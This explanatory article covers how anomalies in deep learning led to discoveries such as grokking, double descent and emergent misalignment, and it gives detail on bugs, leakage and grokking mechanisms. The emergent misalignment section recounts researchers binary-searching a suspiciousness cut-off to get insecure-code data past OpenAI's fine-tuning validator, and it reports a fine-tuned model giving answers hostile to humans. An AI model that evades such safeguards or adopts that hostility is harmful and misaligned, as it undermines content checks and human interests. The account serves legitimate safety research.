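# Unexpected anomalies that led to discoveries in deep learning

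## Bugs, artefacts and real phenomena: the terms and the problem

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers often find anomalies, results that contradict their expectations and that nobody can yet explain. Experienced researchers tell newcomers that a shocking result is probably a bug, and one rule of thumb is that the chance is 80%. Yet some of the field's best-known findings, including grokking, double descent and emergent misalignment, began as shocking results.

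### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called its parameters. A small research network has thousands of them, and a large language model has hundreds of billions. They start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

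Training improves a network's answers using a training set, a collection of examples with their correct answers. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers were. It then works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps thousands or millions of times. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is zero if the network gave the correct class a probability of 1, and −log(1/10), about 2.30, if it gave ten classes equal probability.

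A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on the training set doesn't show that it will do well on new ones. Doing well on the training set but badly on new examples is called overfitting. To detect it, researchers test the network on a test set, which is a set of examples they never train on. Good performance on new examples is called generalisation, and it is the usual goal. A common guard against overfitting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if training on the examples keeps making it larger.

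Several choices in training are random, including the starting parameters and the order of the examples. A single number, the seed, determines them all, so two runs that differ only in seed produce different networks.

Training a language model (a network that predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text) from scratch is expensive, so most people fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 mostly Greek examples. Before fine-tuning, the models wrote out their reasoning in Greek in none of 1,000 cases, even when the question was in Greek. Afterwards, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time.

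### One jump, four explanations

Suppose a researcher is training a small network to add large numbers. In the evening it gets 3% of the test sums right, and by morning it gets 90%.

One possible cause is a bug, a mistake in code, data handling or settings that makes the experiment differ from the one the researcher intended. For example, the job may have crashed and restarted, and the restarted script may have split the data into training and test sets again. The network would then have trained on most of the test sums and could score 90% from memory. This kind of error, called leakage, is common. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists leakage errors that affected 648 papers across 30 fields.

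Leakage can also happen without anyone mishandling the test set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company grew suspicious of a popular programming test after its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One task required a specific parameter name that the task description didn't mention, but the model's written reasoning contained the name and the software version that introduced it. The test was drawn from public code, which such models train on.

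Nothing need be wrong with the code, though. An artefact is a pattern that comes from the way somebody measured, plotted or sampled, although the program runs as intended. Say the answers have ten digits and a sum counts as right only if all ten are right. If the network gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Whole sums right | Average wrong digits per sum |
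|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Between the second row and the last, the network improves steadily when scored by the digit, but dramatically when scored by the whole sum. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this relationship between the two scores to explain why larger language models seemed to acquire abilities all at once. They took the answers that models of the GPT-3 family gave to arithmetic problems and changed only the scoring, from all-or-nothing to a count of the wrong pieces in each answer. With the new scoring, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping.

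The result could also be luck. The network really can add and its score is accurate, but nineteen other runs of the same script with different seeds might all have stayed at 3%. It would then be a mistake to credit whatever the researcher had changed the day before. Kirouane and Petrocheilos nearly made this mistake. They had spent weeks comparing training recipes, and had built five new datasets to repair an apparent drop in accuracy, before they trained one configuration three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the 7.7-point gap was bigger than every effect they had been interpreting. They estimated that confirming even the largest of those effects would have taken about 11 seeds for each recipe, which was more than they could run.

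Chance can change the measured size of an effect without changing its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that one small model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Harmfulness still rose well above that of the original model in every case the study tried, so a single run would have been enough to find the direction of the effect but not its size.

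Finally, the network may have learned a rule for addition overnight. If so, the jump could be a phenomenon, a regularity that reappears when others repeat the experiment with different code, data or models. Similar jumps occur in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, using copies saved during training. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability a model assigned to the correct continuation stayed near zero, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. That probability is a graded measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't account for the jump.

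The team then found that the jump coincided with a change in the patterns of a few attention heads, components that set how much each position in a text draws on each earlier one. When the researchers imposed the patterns from just after the jump on the copy of the model from just before it, most of the ability appeared early. This is good evidence for a change inside the model. The timing of the change still depended on the seed, and in some of the smaller models the change never happened.

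An anomaly can have more than one cause. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained addition networks of many sizes from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training set. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that managed the longer sums and one that failed. The clusters remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure. A plot of a single seed across sizes may show a sudden leap or a steady rise, depending on which cluster each run lands in, so a leap is partly due to chance and partly due to a real split between the runs.

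A phenomenon can also be real without being important. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that several well-known phenomena exist but argue that they seldom occur in practical applications. They address which phenomena deserve study, but not how to establish that a phenomenon is real.

### Why the mistakes are silent

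In ordinary programming, a mistake often causes a crash or a visibly wrong answer, but a faulty training script usually runs to the end and produces a plausible, falling loss curve. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that causes wrong computation or behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message.

Training compensates for faults in the code because it lowers the loss under whatever conditions the code creates. Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of a programmer who adds mirror images to the training set and forgets to swap "left" and "right" in the answers. The network can still work quite well, because it can learn to detect mirrored images and reverse its answer for those. Most of the mistakes Karpathy lists make a network slightly worse. A few make it look much better, and these are the most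 likely to pass for a discovery. One example is an off-by-one error that feeds the network the word it is supposed to predict.

Large projects have bugs too. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one in BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that the company Hugging Face trained on 384 processors over three and a half months. Some layers existed as identical copies on several processors. A fault in a software library limited the size of updates on the first processor only, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the drift only after 10 days, while investigating something else. When Jiang and colleagues recreated the fault in a small model, merging the drifted copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. Their slides on the same work also mention BloombergGPT, whose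 training applied weight decay to all parameters by mistake.

A bug can go unfixed for years after someone notices it. Many people train with batches too large for their computer's memory, so the software processes each batch in pieces and combines the results. The correct loss is the average over all the words in the batch, but widely used libraries averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 10 words with a total loss of 20 and another has 90 words with a total loss of 90, the correct figure is 110/100, or 1.1, while the faulty method gives (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5. The resulting loss curve has its usual shape but the wrong values. According to Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, someone first spotted the error in 2021. The fix came in October 2024, after another user had rediscovered it.

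Two laboratories that had used the same library would have got the same wrong loss and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. Of the 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues traced to a cause, 32% came from the user's own code and 32% from the shared framework beneath it. Most of the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers. Repeating an experiment with independent code is therefore a much better check than rerunning the same script.

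A clean report from an automatic checker makes a bug less likely but does not rule one out. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that compares each part of a training run with a trusted reference. The system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across 13 combinations of framework and model. Checkers that examine less of the run miss more. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents one that examines a model before training starts. It caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys planted in unfamiliar models, but only 3 of 28 real bugs from a programmers' forum were of a kind that any such tool could detect.

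The deeper difficulty, as Gwardys points out, is that nobody knows the correct output of the program under test. A programmer who writes a sorting routine can check whether the list is in order, but a researcher who trains a network seldom has a theory precise enough to predict the loss curve. There is an exact prediction for the start of training, when a ten-class network should have a loss of about 2.30, and *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends checking it. After that, researchers base their expectations on earlier runs, other people's papers and habit, so when a result violates an expectation, the expectation itself may be wrong.

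### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Some of the four explanations are easy to test. Repeating the run with several seeds will usually show whether the result was luck. Rescoring the same outputs with a graded measure will reveal an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and requires no new training. But rescoring can't detect a bug in the training itself, because the bug has already affected the outputs.

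Controlled experiments also show what an anomaly depends on. The researcher trains a second network that differs in only one factor and checks whether the anomaly persists. A bug shared by both networks may distort the comparison, so replication by other people using different code is especially strong evidence.

Inspecting the inside of a trained network addresses leakage directly, because a network that looks up memorised answers should differ internally from one that computes them. The findings apply to the network inspected, and others may work differently. A mathematical proof that an effect must occur in a simplified model avoids bugs in training scripts because it doesn't use any, but someone still has to show that real networks resemble the model.

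An explanation that only fits the curve afterwards is worth very little. To illustrate this, Jeffares and van der Schaar jokingly counted the prime numbers among the rounded parameters of some networks and found that the count tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking.

Researchers' first-hand accounts can tell us what they expected and what they suspected first. But researchers give these accounts after they know the outcome, and they probably never give one for a surprise that turned out to be a typing error. Surveys of silent bugs count bugs, not surprises, so they can't be used to estimate how often a surprise comes from a bug. To estimate that, someone has to watch scientists at work and record their unexpected results as they occur, including those that lead to no discovery.

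## How grokking, double descent and emergent misalignment were first noticed

Researchers found grokking and emergent misalignment while running experiments for other reasons. Several people saw double descent over the three decades before most of the field paid attention to it.

### Grokking

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, wanted to know how many example sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers. At first their models memorised the examples and failed on new sums. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, the pair then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours and found that the models had learned to add. They and their colleagues gave the name "grokking" to generalisation that happens long after a network has fitted its training set perfectly.

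The usual practice of early stopping would have prevented the discovery. Researchers stop training when performance on held-back examples no longer improves, because further training tends to make overfitting worse. After a few hours, the OpenAI models looked like ordinary failures that had learned only their training examples.

The research question made the accident more likely to lead to a discovery. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports that the long delay is typical when the training set is close to the smallest one that works. With more examples, performance on old and new sums tends to improve together. Anyone studying how few examples are enough will train on sets close to the minimum. If Burda and Edwards had made the same mistake in a project with plenty of data, they would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

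Grokking is popularly said to have been discovered when a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* quotes Alethea Power, who led the work, telling a conference in September 2022 that the team had got lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful". The article adds that a team member went on vacation without stopping the training, and that automatic tests alerted the others to the network's sudden accuracy. The paper by Power and colleagues does not mention a holiday or any other accident, and presents late generalisation as one of several findings about small datasets.

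Both magazines report that somebody forgot a run and that the extra training produced the result, but the details differ. In one version, two people return to several finished experiments. In Quanta Magazine's version, the colleagues of one absent person, whom it does not name, see the result first. Somebody who had heard the story in a video could not find the word "vacation" in the paper and asked for the name on the forum Hacker News, in *Who discovered grokking and why is the name hard to find?* Retellings that have a lone discoverer, or a run of exactly a week, add details that neither magazine reports.

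Andrej Karpathy described a similar surprise in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, almost three years before the grokking paper. He had accidentally left a model training over the winter break, and in January it was state of the art. He warned readers not to stop training just because the loss on held-out data seems to be levelling off. The *‘grokking (NN)’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes this post among works on grokking.

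It may not have been grokking, though. Karpathy gave no task, numbers or training curve, so nobody can tell whether the model improved suddenly, long after memorising its training set, or just gradually over a few weeks. Gradual improvement seems more likely. Power and colleagues note that practitioners were already used to small late improvements, and a small improvement can be enough to set a record. Karpathy also offered the story as a practical tip about patience, in a guide that recommends early stopping a few paragraphs earlier, and gave readers no result to reproduce or explain.

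### Emergent misalignment

In October 2024 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit research group TruthfulAI, and several colleagues had just submitted a paper to a conference. It was about whether a language model fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour. The paper was good enough to publish, but the team decided to strengthen it with more experiments, mostly on backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour.

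The team also had a backlog of failed experiments. In one, they had planned to fine-tune a model to write code with security holes and then ask whether it knew it was doing so. But OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which automatically checks every training file, had rejected theirs because too many examples seemed to violate the company's usage policies.

Betley spent about a month on other things before trying again. Betley first deleted the examples that looked most suspicious, such as those with a variable called "evil_payload", but the validator still rejected the file. Betley then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate from 0 to 100 how suspicious each example would look to a layperson, and looked for the highest cut-off that the validator would accept.

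Betley used binary search to find the right cut-off. This involves submitting the file with a cut-off in the middle of the range, then raising the cut-off if the validator accepts the file and lowering it if not. Each submission halves the remaining range, so seven are enough to find the right cut-off among 101. The resulting file had 6,000 examples.

The effect depended heavily on the size of the file, and it was very weak when the team later tried 2,000 examples. If the validator had been slightly stricter, Betley would have had to discard more of the data and would quite likely have missed the effect. Betley could also have missed it by giving up on OpenAI and switching to a freely downloadable model, since the effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in any open model the team tried. Betley had chosen OpenAI's service largely because it was convenient.

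The plan was to ask the fine-tuned model about its code. While trying it out, Betley also asked how aligned it was with human values, and still doesn't know what prompted the question. The fine-tuned model gave itself a much lower rating than the original model gave itself.

This was weak evidence, because a model's description of itself can be wrong. Betley told a colleague, Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested testing the model's behaviour by asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused. A well-behaved model would also have refused, so they could reasonably have stopped there. Instead they asked for its "three thoughts about humans and AIs" and, after some attempts, got an answer that was clearly misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests. They had found emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour in a language model after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example.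 In their conference slides, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues call it "a coincidental discovery".

The chance of seeing a misaligned answer shows how lucky that last step was. With the wording the team eventually settled on, the "three thoughts" question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all n answers look normal is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a hypothetical effect that appears in 1% of answers.

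| Answers sampled | Chance of at least one bad answer, at 5% | Chance of at least one bad answer, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Betley doesn't remember the original wording, but is certain the team sampled far fewer than 100 answers. With ten, they would probably have missed the effect, and they would have needed 14 for an even chance of seeing it. So either they got lucky with the sampling, or their first wording produced more bad answers than the later one.

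The discovery also depended on the decision to run more experiments, the persistence with the validator, the stray question and the colleague's suggestion. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps would give a misleadingly small number, because any event looks improbable if the path to it is described in enough detail, and there were other paths to this one. As Betley points out, somebody else on the team might have asked the model whether it was aligned. Nobody knows how to calculate the total chance of finding the effect across all possible routes.

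There is a little evidence that the team's way of working helped. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans, the director of TruthfulAI, describes another effect that the group found by accident. They had fine-tuned models to answer with bird names that went out of use after the nineteenth century. Some of the models then behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century, and one gave the electric telegraph as a recent invention. This second accident suggests that the researchers often ask their models questions unrelated to the experiment, though two cases are too few to show much.

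Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted emergent misalignment. The team ran a small survey asking people to predict the result before they learned it, and the respondents did not expect it. Because hindsight could not affect these predictions, they are better evidence that the result was surprising than the researchers' own memory of being surprised.

### Double descent

The researchers who named double descent found it by trying to resolve a contradiction between what statistics textbooks taught and what people who trained neural networks were doing.

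Textbooks taught that a model with too few parameters can't capture the pattern in its training set, while a model with too many also fits the accidents in it, such as wrong answers and measurement errors. As a model grows, its error on new examples should therefore fall and then rise, and a model that fits its training set perfectly should do badly on anything new. Yet people who trained neural networks chose ones large enough to fit the training set perfectly, and these often did very well on new examples. Some did well even when many of the answers in the training set were wrong.

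In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) argued that textbooks and practitioners were describing two parts of the same curve. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training set exactly. In one experiment, they trained networks on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, each with ten possible answers, and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters.

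*Deep Double Descent*, by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, gives an example that doesn't involve a neural network. Suppose we want to recover a cubic curve from some slightly inaccurate points. A straight line misses many of the points, and a cubic does well. If we keep adding higher powers of x until the fitted curve can only just pass through every point, it is a terrible match for the original. But at degree 1,000, the fitted curve passes through every point and also stays close to the original.

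A reader of their post objected that the last part depends on how the polynomials are scaled, and that with another natural scaling the high-degree curve overfits badly. Nakkiran and colleagues tried that scaling and agreed that the curve looked quite different, with narrow spikes at the data points. Its test error was still much lower than at the peak.

Belkin and colleagues suggested several reasons why researchers might have overlooked the second descent. Statisticians had mostly worked with a small, fixed set of input variables, so they had no reason to keep enlarging the model. When they did use more flexible models, they nearly always added a penalty similar to weight decay, which flattens the peak. Another family of models could easily have revealed the second descent, but people used these models to save computing time, which they do only when they are much smaller than the training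 set.

The peak is hard to find in neural networks for other reasons too. It covers a narrow range of sizes, so a researcher who tries a few widely spaced sizes can miss it and conclude that bigger is always better. Early stopping also hides it, just as it would have hidden grokking. With a big enough dataset, the networks may never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand categories, might take a billion parameters, more than many networks for that task had. Even in a suitable experiment, the peak can be small. Nakkiran and colleagues found it "easy to miss" unless they deliberately made some of the training answers wrong, as they did with 15% of them in their main example.

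But *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a 2020 letter by Loog, Viering and colleagues to the journal that had published the 2019 paper, listed sightings of double descent going back 30 years. In 1989 F. Vallet and two colleagues showed the effect in simple linear models trained on artificial data. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for very large models of this kind in particular settings, that performance improves as soon as one moves away from the peak. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look very similar to those in the 2019 paper.

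Vallet and colleagues kept their model the same size and gave it more examples. A peak in the resulting error curve means that more data can make a model worse. Thirty years later, Nakkiran and colleagues found the same thing in networks that translate between languages, where at some sizes 4.5 times as much training data gave worse results. They called this surprising, "at least to us". Their surprise was reasonable because they were studying far more complicated models, but someone who knew the 1989 work might have expected the result.

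The dispute over credit is fairly narrow. Belkin and colleagues had cited several earlier observations in neural networks, the oldest from 1997. Loog and colleagues accepted that the 2019 paper went well beyond the early work, because it showed the same curve in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The early sightings got little attention partly because they appeared in physics and pattern-recognition publications, which many deep learning researchers probably never read, and partly because they concerned a kind of model that few people had a practical reason to use at the time. By 2018, many researchers were training networks that could fit their training sets perfectly, and they wanted to know why this worked.

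### What discovery stories can't tell us

These histories are good evidence of what nearly prevented each discovery. Early stopping usually saves time and reduces overfitting, and OpenAI's validator exists to keep harmful material out of training. Both are reasonable, but they can also hide unexpected effects. To find more of these effects, researchers could continue a few runs long past the point where they would normally stop, try model sizes between the usual ones, or ask a fine-tuned model about subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning.

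We can't learn from these cases how many similar leads were bugs or were missed, because researchers rarely write those up. Suppose ten teams had fine-tuned the same model as Betley and each had sampled ten answers to the "three thoughts" question. On average, six of the teams would have seen nothing unusual and had nothing to report. Double descent is an exception because the people who saw it early published their observations, which Loog and colleagues could later find.

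Even the successful cases are poorly recorded. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes the commentator Janus, who wished that more researchers would share their process as this team did. Betley wrote the story down within months, but by then the exact wording of the question was lost and nobody had kept a count of the samples, so we can't work out how lucky the discovery was.

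## Grokking: evidence from reading the trained network

Researchers can't distinguish grokking from leakage by the training curve alone. They have better evidence for grokking because it occurs in networks small enough that they can work out how the trained network gets its answers.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained networks to fill in the blanks of tables much like multiplication tables. One table covered addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. Others covered division, polynomials and the ways of reordering five objects. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Each network was trained on a random part of its table and tested on the rest.

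The networks were transformers, the type used for language models, but with only two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training set almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the time taken to reach high test accuracy to the time taken to fit the training set, which here is about 1,000.

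With smaller training sets, networks took much longer to generalise, though the time they needed to fit the training set hardly changed. For one table of reorderings, when the training set held 25–30% of the entries, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Compounded over five points, that increase makes the median time five to eight times as long.

The networks never learned some tables. They failed on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of the entries. This is evidence against a bug in the shared code, because leaking test entries into training should have produced high scores on this table too.

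Weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most other changes the team tried. But the best-known run used none, because the team wanted to show how late generalisation can begin.

Other groups have since reproduced the effect many times, so it was not a chance result. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), for example, reports it for addition modulo 97 in the original set-up.

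### The algorithm in the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,800. Its test accuracy on the other 8,900 or so rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

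The network adds by rotating. Addition modulo 7 is like moving the hand of a clock with seven hours, where each hour is an angle of w = 2π/7. To add 5 and 4, we start at 5 and move forward 4 hours. That makes 9 hours, or one full turn plus 2, so the answer is 2.

The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

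cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

With a = 5, b = 4 and c = 2, a+b−c is 7, which is one full turn, so the score is cos(2π) = 1, the highest possible. Every other candidate leaves the hand short of a full turn or past it, and scores less. The table shows the scores for all seven candidates, both with this angle per hour and with twice the angle.

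| Candidate c | Score with w = 2π/7 | Score with w = 4π/7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 1 at both angles, but the highest-scoring wrong answers differ between them, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out more. This matters much more with 113 numbers, where any single angle gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998. The network used five angles, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 2π/113, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

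People can find patterns in anything with enough parameters, so the team checked whether the network depends on this one. They approximated the network's outputs with a sum of five cosine terms, one per key frequency, and chose the size of each term to fit the outputs as closely as possible. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs. When they used it in place of the network's own outputs, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part that the formula leaves out had made the predictions slightly worse.

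They also ran ablations, experiments that delete part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they blocked the paths by which the key frequencies reach the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

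### Why the algorithm rules out leaked answers

The cosine formula shows that the network didn't simply memorize test sums leaked into training. Reproducing the curve can't show this, because a script that leaks the test sums will leak them again when someone reruns it. Once we know the five frequencies, the formula has only five adjustable numbers, too few to store 8,900 separate answers, yet it gets the test sums right with great confidence. The trained network must therefore contain a general rule for addition, whatever it saw in training.

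This doesn't quite settle whether the delay is real. If a crash halfway through training had added the test sums to the training set, the extra data might have helped the network find the rule, and a bug would have caused the sudden improvement. To rule that out, we need to know when the rule appeared.

### The circuit forms before test accuracy moves

Nanda and colleagues answered this by tracking the growth of the cosine circuit during training. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. They used two measures of the circuit's growth, called progress measures, and applied both to copies of the network from different stages of training.

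Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it measures how well the network would do with the cosine circuit alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set when the key frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network could still do from memory.

For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The rise in excluded loss means that the network was relying less on memory. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, when the circuit was already in place and weight decay was removing the remaining memorised answers.

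The circuit grew steadily over 8,000 epochs, which a crash or a sudden change in the data would not explain well. The team found similar results when it changed the random seed, the number of layers or the modulus.

The method has limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues had to know the key frequencies before they could track them, and they could not predict when a network would grok. The analysis also took a great deal of manual work on a very small network.

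### Why generalisation comes late

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Many parameter settings with a large norm fit the training set, but good test performance needs a norm in a narrow middle range. A network that starts with too large a norm quickly reaches a nearby setting that memorises the training set. The training loss is then almost zero, so its gradient hardly changes the parameters.

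But weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. If their norm starts at w₀ and weight decay has strength γ, the norm after time t is about w₀e^(−γt). It reaches the right size, w₁, after a time of ln(w₀/w₁)/γ, so halving the weight decay should double the wait. The team confirmed this in small networks that learned to imitate another network.

The team also induced grokking in networks that recognise handwritten digits, which don't normally grok, by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and making the starting parameters larger. In arithmetic tasks, keeping the norm small almost eliminated the delay.

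Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, compared circuits that memorise examples with circuits that apply a general rule. Once a network fits its training set, it can lower the loss further by giving the same answers with more confidence. This usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers from small parameters. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every example it has to store, whereas a general rule is equally efficient for any number of examples. Above a critical training set size, the rule is more efficient, and training gradually shifts the network towards it. Generalisation is delayed because the rule takes longer to learn.

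This account led to predictions of two effects that nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, it should return to memorising and lose its test accuracy. Near the critical size, a network may settle on a mixture of the two circuits, and so generalise late and only partly. Varma and colleagues looked for both effects and found them, naming them ungrokking and semi-grokking. One semi-grokked network reached a test accuracy of 83%. These successful predictions are strong evidence for the account.

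But weight decay can't fully explain grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network still grokked, and its weight norm rose as it did.

One explanation for the delay is that the network changes how it learns. Its inner layers compute features, which are combinations of the inputs that later layers use. At first the network may be "lazy", meaning that it keeps its initial random features and only adjusts how it combines them. That can be enough to fit the training set. The network generalises later, after it learns features that suit the task.

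One example shows why the amount of data matters. The inputs were lists of D numbers, and the correct answer was a quadratic function of them. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while a network that learns features needs a number proportional to D. With D = 100, that means roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. Between those amounts, the network can generalise only after it has learned new features.

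To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's outputs by a constant. A large constant makes a network lazier, because tiny parameter changes can then fit the training set. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it made grokking disappear, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting parameters also make a network lazy, which could explain why they cause grokking in *Omnigrok*.

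In all of these explanations, the network quickly reaches a solution that works only on the training set, and a slower process replaces it with one that generalises. All of them also imply that the delay is long only when the training set is neither too small nor too large. They are partly compatible, since *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) says weight decay can trigger or speed up the shift from lazy learning to feature learning. They disagree mainly about whether the weight norm matters in itself, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal role as still unclear.

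### A rounding fault that can prevent grokking

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar, yet the best-known run of Power and colleagues grokked without any. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that a rounding error often determines whether such networks grok.

The error occurs in the softmax, the final step that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each output, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Computers usually do this with 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits, so adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1.

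*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example with three classes, in which the raw outputs are 9, −9 and −9 and the first class is correct. The true loss is log(1 + 2e⁻¹⁸), or about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, but the standard code rounds 1 + 2e⁻¹⁸ to 1 and returns a loss of exactly zero. The training signal for the correct class's output also becomes zero.

Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Most networks never become confident enough for it to happen, but grokking experiments continue training long after the network has fitted its training set. Training can then keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the network's outputs, which leaves its answers unchanged but causes the rounding error.

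In networks trained without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when softmax collapse set in. The collapse came later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with 16-bit ones. With a small enough training set, it came before test accuracy had improved at all, and the run looked like ordinary overfitting. When the team deliberately set the signal from the correct class to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

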